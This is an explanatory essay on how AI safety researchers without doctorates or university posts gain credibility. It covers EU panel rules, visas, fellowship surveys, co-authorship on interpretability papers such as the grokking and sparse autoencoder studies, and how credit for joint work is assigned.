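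The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience". Candidates also needed professional experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as evaluating models, cybersecurity or measuring the computing power used in training.

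Applicants could satisfy the rule on doctorates through work alone, but everyone, including professors, had to show scientific impact. The Commission didn't say what would prove it. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of motivation, and the Commission could ask for publications later. It also accepted statements from national authorities attesting to a candidate's expertise. Such a statement might help someone without a doctorate who had already worked for a government, but a person who writes only on forums would have trouble getting one.

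Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't need an employer's backing. But they may not work for, or have a contractual relationship with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. This excludes Olah for as long as he works at Anthropic, whatever his qualifications. A person on an Anthropic fellowship would probably have to finish it first. The rule doesn't exclude an independent researcher living on a philanthropic grant, though candidates must declare their employment, consultancies and research funding from the past five years.

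Nationality probably excluded more strong candidates than education did. At least four fifths of the panel, or 48 members, were to come from the European Union or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Commission also wanted one to three members from each of those 30 countries, provided that qualified people applied and the panel still covered the necessary subjects. If every country had a suitable candidate, that minimum would fill half the seats. Americans and other outside candidates could compete for at most 12 places, whether or not they had a doctorate or a professorship.

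The University of Hamburg (2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had applied for the 60 seats, so fewer than 6% succeeded. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the members' experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and social effects. Universities hold a large share of the seats that are easy to trace. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine learning researchers, counted ten of its affiliates among the 60 members, and Hamburg was announcing that one of its professors, Judith Simon, had been selected.

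Tech Jack Solutions (2026) also lists Adam Gleave, though it recommends checking its list against the official one. If he is a member, at least one member has a doctorate but works for a nonprofit. That would show that the Commission doesn't require a university post, but not that it has ever accepted "equivalent experience" in place of a doctorate. This is easy to check, because the Commission has promised to publish every member's CV. If all 60 members have doctorates, the option of equivalent experience made no difference in practice, though the reason might be that few people without a doctorate applied.

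### Witnesses and citations

Legislatures are much less formal, and a committee can invite anyone it finds useful. In September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard evidence on AI oversight from Helen Toner, who has a master's degree in security studies but no doctorate. She did have an academic affiliation, working on strategy at a Georgetown University research center that studies technology and security. She had also been on OpenAI's board when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

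The hearing was about insiders' views of AI companies, so the senators probably cared most about what Toner had seen there, which no degree could have replaced. Her case shows that researchers can get a hearing from lawmakers without a doctorate, but she is hardly typical of those who lack one. Inviting a witness also commits a legislature to very little. Britain relies far more on Bloom, whom it pays to run research that informs its own testing of AI systems.

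Researchers without academic affiliations may find it easier to get their results to lawmakers than to appear before them in person. In April 2026, a witness from the America First Policy Institute gave a House committee written testimony about Chinese efforts to acquire American AI (Mahmood, 2026). An early footnote cites Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in the field, for an estimate that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average. The footnote gives Emberson's name, the title, the organization and the date, but not Emberson's education. A legislator would have to judge the estimate by Epoch AI's reputation or by looking up the method.

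Much safety research probably reaches governments through a witness or adviser who has already judged it reliable. The House members' complaint about self-referential findings has some force here. By Goldman's reasoning, several organizations that cite each other may give an official little more evidence than one would.

### Visas

A researcher who wants to join a team in the United States may also have to satisfy immigration officers, who usually know nothing about AI safety. One route is the O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability" in fields that include science and business. It has no degree requirement. Under the rules in force in 2025, an applicant without a major international award such as a Nobel Prize had to provide evidence of at least three of these eight kinds:

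- recognized awards for excellence in the field
- membership of associations that demand outstanding achievement
- coverage of the person's work in professional publications or major media
- judging the work of others
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- an essential role at an organization with a distinguished reputation
- high pay

Officers then consider all the evidence together, so three items don't guarantee a visa. The petition normally includes an opinion from a peer group or another expert in the field, similar to the references private employers rely on.

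None of the eight kinds of evidence requires a university post, and a safety researcher can gather several of them outside academia. Reviewing papers for a conference counts as judging others' work. Leading a team at Anthropic might establish an essential role and high pay, and widely used software might count as an original contribution. Olah would have little difficulty with this list. Bloom probably would have struggled in mid-2023, because his software was the only strong item in his record. A new PhD with a couple of ordinary papers might struggle too, because a doctorate isn't one of the eight.

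The more common H-1B work visa has stricter education rules because it is for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject. Three years of skilled work can substitute for each missing year of college, so someone with no college education would generally need 12 years. Few people have worked on AI safety for that long, though earlier years in software might count.

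Both routes also depend on an institution. People can't petition for their own O-1A visas, so an American employer or agent has to file for them. Someone who lives on a personal grant would have to find an organization to sponsor them before an officer looked at any of their work.

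## How some researchers gained standing through co-authors, affiliations and later degrees

People without an institution often need to rely on someone else's for a visa petition, a federal grant or an arXiv endorsement. Some have written papers with university researchers or joined a fellowship or nonprofit, and a few have enrolled for a doctorate after doing safety research. Any of these can teach a person to do better research, give strangers a reason to trust them, or give them access to mentors, collaborators and computing power. The best route for a newcomer depends on which of these benefits they need, since a recognizable name won't help someone who lacks training, and those who only need the name can avoid spending five years on a doctorate.

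### From a forum post to a leading conference

Neel Nanda, who supervised Bloom, has only an undergraduate degree. He writes in *About Me* that he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent a year on internships, including one at DeepMind. He then worked at Anthropic under Olah. In 2022 he left and began doing research without an institutional affiliation, but he already knew people at two leading AI companies.

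A few months later, Nanda announced his first results in *Interlude*, on a puzzle called grokking. A small neural network learning to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, first memorizes its examples and much later suddenly starts getting new ones right. Nanda found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add them by rotating around a circle, and that this method developed gradually, well before its answers to new problems improved.

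To answer *a* + *b*, the network scores each possible answer *c* with a few waves of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

which all peak together when *c* is correct. The main network in the study relied on five values of *k*. Removing any one of the five made its error much larger, while removing everything else from its output cut the error by 70%. Nanda published the code, so a reader can repeat these tests without knowing anything about his education.

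The full write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, appeared on the Alignment Forum in August 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) then turned it into an academic paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith listed themselves as independent researchers, while Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt gave Berkeley as their affiliation. Steinhardt was one of the advisers who had assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. Nanda and colleagues presented the grokking paper in a talk at ICLR 2023, where the organizers marked it as a "top 25% paper".

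According to the paper's contribution statement, Nanda worked out the network's algorithm and divided its training into phases. Lieberum built a minimal version of the experiment and noticed the repeating patterns inside the network, and Smith ran variations. Chan shaped the argument, helped with the technical writing and tested how far the result held in other small networks. Steinhardt edited the paper and suggested presenting the findings as "progress measures", quantities that improve smoothly before a sudden jump in performance. The Berkeley authors therefore contributed the framing and much of the checking, but Nanda had already published the central discovery without them.

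Chan was a doctoral student at Berkeley in January 2023 and was also working at METR, according to MATS's *Lawrence Chan*. METR's *Lawrence Chan* later described him as a former PhD student and listed only his degrees from the University of Pennsylvania. He apparently had no doctorate when he helped Nanda, and may never have finished one. But he knew how to write for academic reviewers, which suggests that an unaffiliated author may gain more from a co-author's experience than from the co-author's academic title.

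In a later review of the project, Nanda wrote that peer review had made the work easier to cite and seem more legitimate, and that the writing, ideas and experiments had become much better, largely thanks to Chan. But he guessed that less than half of the project's benefit in drawing people to the field came from publishing at ICLR, and thought going viral on Twitter had done far more to make people aware of it. He also regretted that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He found academic conventions tedious and was grateful that Chan had done almost all of that work. A researcher without such a co-author would have to learn the conventions or do without the paper.

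The result has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated this way of tracking what a network learns.

The paper's effect on Nanda's career is harder to judge. In an interview that the podcast AXRP (2023) released that February, the host introduced him as an independent researcher. He soon joined Google DeepMind, and took over its interpretability team a few months later when the leader unexpectedly stepped down. Nanda thinks the paper substantially helped his career and says it is often what people know him for. But he told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, because he entered a tiny field just before it grew. He had also worked at Anthropic, and he wrote in the paper that the project would never have happened without the mentoring he got there from Olah and his team. A researcher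 who only found a Berkeley co-author would lack most of the advantages Nanda had.

### A conference paper with no university on it

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained a small second network to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", and found these easier to explain than neurons.

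The second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns by minimizing

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

where *x* is the original activity, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *c* lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalizes an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. The method lost some information. When Cunningham and colleagues put the reconstruction back into one layer of a small model, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts text rose from 25 to 40. By their automated measure, the features were also hardly easier to explain than those from older methods in the model's final layer.

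ICLR 2024 accepted the paper, although no author listed a university. Hoagy Cunningham listed MATS and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that does open AI research. Aidan Ewart listed EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Logan Riggs listed EleutherAI, Lee Sharkey listed Apollo Research, and Robert Huben listed no affiliation. The preprint's three joint lead authors all gave Gmail addresses.

None of the five listed their degrees, so the case is evidence about university posts, not about doctorates. It shows that a paper can get into a leading conference without an academic co-author. But the team included an experienced researcher, Sharkey, who had tried the method earlier with two other people in a report on the Alignment Forum. Cunningham and colleagues say that this report motivated their paper.

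Donors and nonprofits supplied the funding and computing resources that a university might have provided. Riggs had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Huben had one from Open Philanthropy. A cloud company gave EleutherAI computing power, and OpenAI provided free use of its models to score the features. The experiments also needed little computing power, as a typical training run took less than an hour on one graphics chip. A group that needed thousands of chips would have found it much harder to work this way.

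Cunningham later co-authored a paper that used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model, according to the references in *SplInterp* (2025). The same references list *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), whose authors include Sharkey, Bloom and Nanda. Some of the criticism of the method therefore came from people who had helped develop and promote it.

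### What a fellowship adds to a name

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "kind of a portable credential", because good work counts wherever the author did it, provided that people take the time to see that it's good. Often they don't have time. Nanda gets more emails than he can answer, so he wants strangers to begin with the most impressive facts about themselves. He said that a big contribution to shared software interests him more than being in a particular lab, but that people are more likely to pay attention to someone from a prestigious lab. A known affiliation may therefore help most before anyone has read the paper.

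The MATS name carries some information because the program turns most people away. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, MATS calculated

$$0.50 \times \text{research skills} + 0.35 \times \text{technical execution} + 0.15 \times \text{soft skills}$$

and reduced the research score by 15% if the person's experience was in a neighboring area, or by 40% if it was in a distant one. Suppose that a physicist with a doctorate scores 90 for research in a distant area, that someone with no degree scores 70 for directly relevant work, and that they tie on everything else. The physicist's 90 shrinks to 54, so the applicant without a degree finishes eight points ahead. On paper this is close to the merit norm. But AI models did the scoring from applicants' own materials, and a famous employer might have impressed them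 as it did the AI reviewers of papers. Mentors then made their own choices from about 600 people who passed.

In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programs, to which 72 people (46%) responded. The highest degree was a doctorate for 20% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a bachelor's for 40%. 68% had published alignment research during or after the program, most commonly as a LessWrong post, and 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS.

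The other 54% of alumni didn't answer, and people who had left the field had less reason to. If a share *p* of respondents did something, the share of all alumni must lie between 0.46*p*, if none of the others did it, and 0.46*p* + 0.54, if all of them did:

| | Respondents | All alumni, lowest possible | All alumni, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a doctorate | 20% | 9% | 63% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |
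| Met a collaborator | 63% | 29% | 83% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't even show that most alumni published anything.

When MATS asked alumni who had advanced past a first interview how the program had helped them get through job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognize. Most alumni also said their publications "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is weak evidence of the program's effect, and only 8% thought it had made a publication much better.

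A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. Asked how the program had made a difference, 32 people mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that people named direct skill development less often than connections and credentials, but that is true only if the résumé, connections and references are counted together, because skills were the most common single answer. It is a little surprising that more people didn't mention a reference, given how much weight employers put on them.

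The publication figures in this survey look similar to those from 2024. Among the 106 respondents whom MATS could match to recent cohorts, about 64% had published something since the program and about a third reported a paper at a top conference. The employment figures are less believable. In the latest cohort, 94% reportedly worked at a safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company, which would require nearly everyone to count in both categories. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper limit on the program's effect.

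Fellowships also help people who already have credentials. Marius Hobbhahn, who had done a PhD in machine learning, says Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because its founders got to know and trust each other there. Sharkey then listed Apollo as his affiliation on the autoencoder paper. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, by contrast, reports having "no academic background". He went from MATS to contract work for METR, testing GPT-4 before its release, and later co-founded a company. MATS features both him and Hobbhahn on its website.

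Joining MATS also had drawbacks for some participants. One former machine learning engineer told the program that staying in the old job would probably have built stronger engineering skills. A doctoral student said that leaving for the program had slightly strained relations with a supervisor, and another alumnus came away feeling out of place in the field. The affiliation also ends with the program. Of the 2024 respondents, 29% were working independently, and one of the others wrote that living on short-term grants had become too stressful.

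### One fellow's paper on steering

Nina Panickssery joined MATS in summer 2023 and worked with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Their work led to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which describes a way to change a language model's behavior without retraining it. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on hundreds of pairs of examples, where one example in each pair showed a behavior, such as refusing a request, and the other didn't. They then added the average difference to the model's activity while it wrote its answer.

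The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in natural language processing. Researchers in that field had complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored their venues, so the award shows that established academics outside the safety community valued the work. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), by other researchers, applied the paper's method to all three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta had released openly.

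Panickssery later became a research scientist at Anthropic and has mentored later fellows. MATS doesn't date the move, so the award may have come after the job offer. Hubinger could also have told his colleagues what Panickssery was like to work with, and by the employers' own account that should have counted for more than the paper. The case shows how a fellowship can lead to both a prize and a job. But MATS doesn't mention Panickssery's education, so the case doesn't show whether either would have been harder to get without a particular degree.

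### Enrolling for a doctorate later

Some people start a doctorate after making progress in the field. In 2024, 50 MATS fellows applied for a four-month extension of the fellowship, and 36 received it. MATS followed up five months after the extension ended and reported that 22% were pursuing a PhD, 33% were doing independent research and 17% had no job.

These percentages come from about 18 replies, so the 22% is four people. The outcomes of the other half of the cohort are unknown, so anywhere from 4 to 22 of the 36 could be in doctoral study. MATS also counts people who were continuing a doctorate, so fewer than four may have newly enrolled. Other numbers in the same report conflict. It gives 6% as working at technical safety organizations in one place and about 17% as having found work at established organizations in another, though the second category may be broader.

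For some of the group, a doctorate may have been the best option left. Most had hoped to work at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. It thought moving into academia seemed more achievable for some. In an earlier survey, more than 60% of respondents worried about their technical readiness, and their concerns included job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. A funded PhD provides an income and a supervisor for about that long.

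In summer 2022, Johannes Treutlein worked through MATS with Hubinger, who was then at MIRI. The collaboration led to a paper on the risks of AI models that predict the world, and Treutlein published a follow-up at an academic conference in 2023. After the fellowship, Treutlein began a computer science PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded by Stuart Russell, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. The doctorate gave Treutlein a university department and academic supervision, which MATS doesn't offer. But it probably wasn't the only reason Anthropic hired Treutlein, because Hubinger had already moved there and knew Treutlein's work.

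Other people have left doctorates early for jobs. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels, a PhD student in interpretability, to drop out a few years before finishing and join his team at Google DeepMind. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey planned to pause a PhD to work under Hubinger at Anthropic. Both employers evidently valued the students' research and didn't need them to have finished their degrees. Nanda recommends treating a PhD as a place to learn and leaving when a better research job appears, though he admits he's biased because he does some of the hiring.

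He also thinks a PhD can offer the freedom to pursue a new line of research without a manager's approval, which companies often don't. Some researchers he respects consider this a crucial reason to do one, and he agrees that being left alone to work out what to study can be one of the best ways to learn to lead research. Other people are miserable in the same conditions. Famous supervisors may have no time for their students, and he has heard of some who delay graduation to keep the students' labor. Like Gleave, he suggests talking to a supervisor's current students first.

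Finishing a doctorate matters most for people who want to lead research at a university, where earlier safety work is seldom accepted in its place. Someone who wants to work at Anthropic or METR may get most of the benefit from the first two or three years of the program.

### How credit can reach the wrong person

Working with a well-known researcher makes a newcomer more likely to write a good paper, but it makes the paper weaker evidence of the newcomer's ability. Suppose 20% of newcomers are capable of leading research. Working alone, 50% of the capable ones and 5% of the others write a good paper in a year. With a strong senior co-author who supplies ideas and corrects mistakes, those shares rise to 80% and 40%.

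| | Capable newcomers who write a good paper | Others who do | Chance that the author of a good paper is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| With a senior co-author | 80% | 40% | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader might reasonably give a professor most of the credit for a joint paper, even though that is unfair to a newcomer who did the work. Merton called this pattern, in which famous scientists get too much credit for shared work, the Matthew effect. It could hurt people without a doctorate or an institution more than others, because readers have less other information about them.

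Earlier posts, contributions statements and references can reduce the problem. Nanda's forum post was public months before the Berkeley version, so anyone could see what he had found without academic co-authors, and the contributions statement made this explicit. A mentor can give the same information privately in a reference. But a fellow who works on a mentor's idea from the first day has no earlier post to point to, and a mentor who has moved on to the next cohort may not remember who thought of what.

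In the grokking and autoencoder papers, the people in the middle of the author list are the most likely to be overlooked. Researchers usually cite the grokking paper as "Nanda et al.", which leaves out Lieberum, who first noticed the patterns, and Chan. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs marked their contributions to the autoencoder preprint as equal, but a short citation of it names only Cunningham. The conference version lists Huben first. *SplInterp* cites that version, while *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still cites the preprint, so the same work adds to Huben's or Cunningham's reputation depending on which version a reader finds.

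Publishing under different names can also make a researcher's work harder to find. Panickssery published the steering paper as Nina Rimsky, and *Angular Steering* (2025) cites it under that name. An employer who searched for papers by Panickssery could miss the steering paper, which won a prize. Missing one paper would matter less for someone with a university web page and a long publication list.

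### The careers that are hard to see

All of these papers are well known, which is why their authors' careers are easy to trace. Nobody has collected the papers that independent researchers wrote with Berkeley co-authors and that every conference rejected. MATS's home page is similarly selective. It quotes 13 alumni, including Bloom and Panickssery, out of more than 527 people who have been through the program. Even if MATS had no effect and each of the 527 had a 2.5% chance of an impressive career, about 13 would have one.

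Selective admission makes the comparison even harder. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, so its fellows would probably have done better than average without the program, just as doctoral students would have without their departments. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly on AI safety or security. Estimating the program's effect would also require the same figure for people it nearly admitted.

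One member of the 2024 MATS extension cohort, presumably Bloom, co-founded Decode Research. At least three others had no paid position five months after the program ended. MATS attributed this partly to its own failure to help them make backup plans, and also to gaps in technical skill and the small number of safety jobs.

All three successful papers also studied the internal workings of small or openly available models, where one person with a modest grant can run the experiments and a stranger can check them. A newcomer working on policy, or on arguments about how a far more capable AI would behave, can rarely offer results that others can check in this way, and may depend more on a known co-author or institution to be taken seriously.
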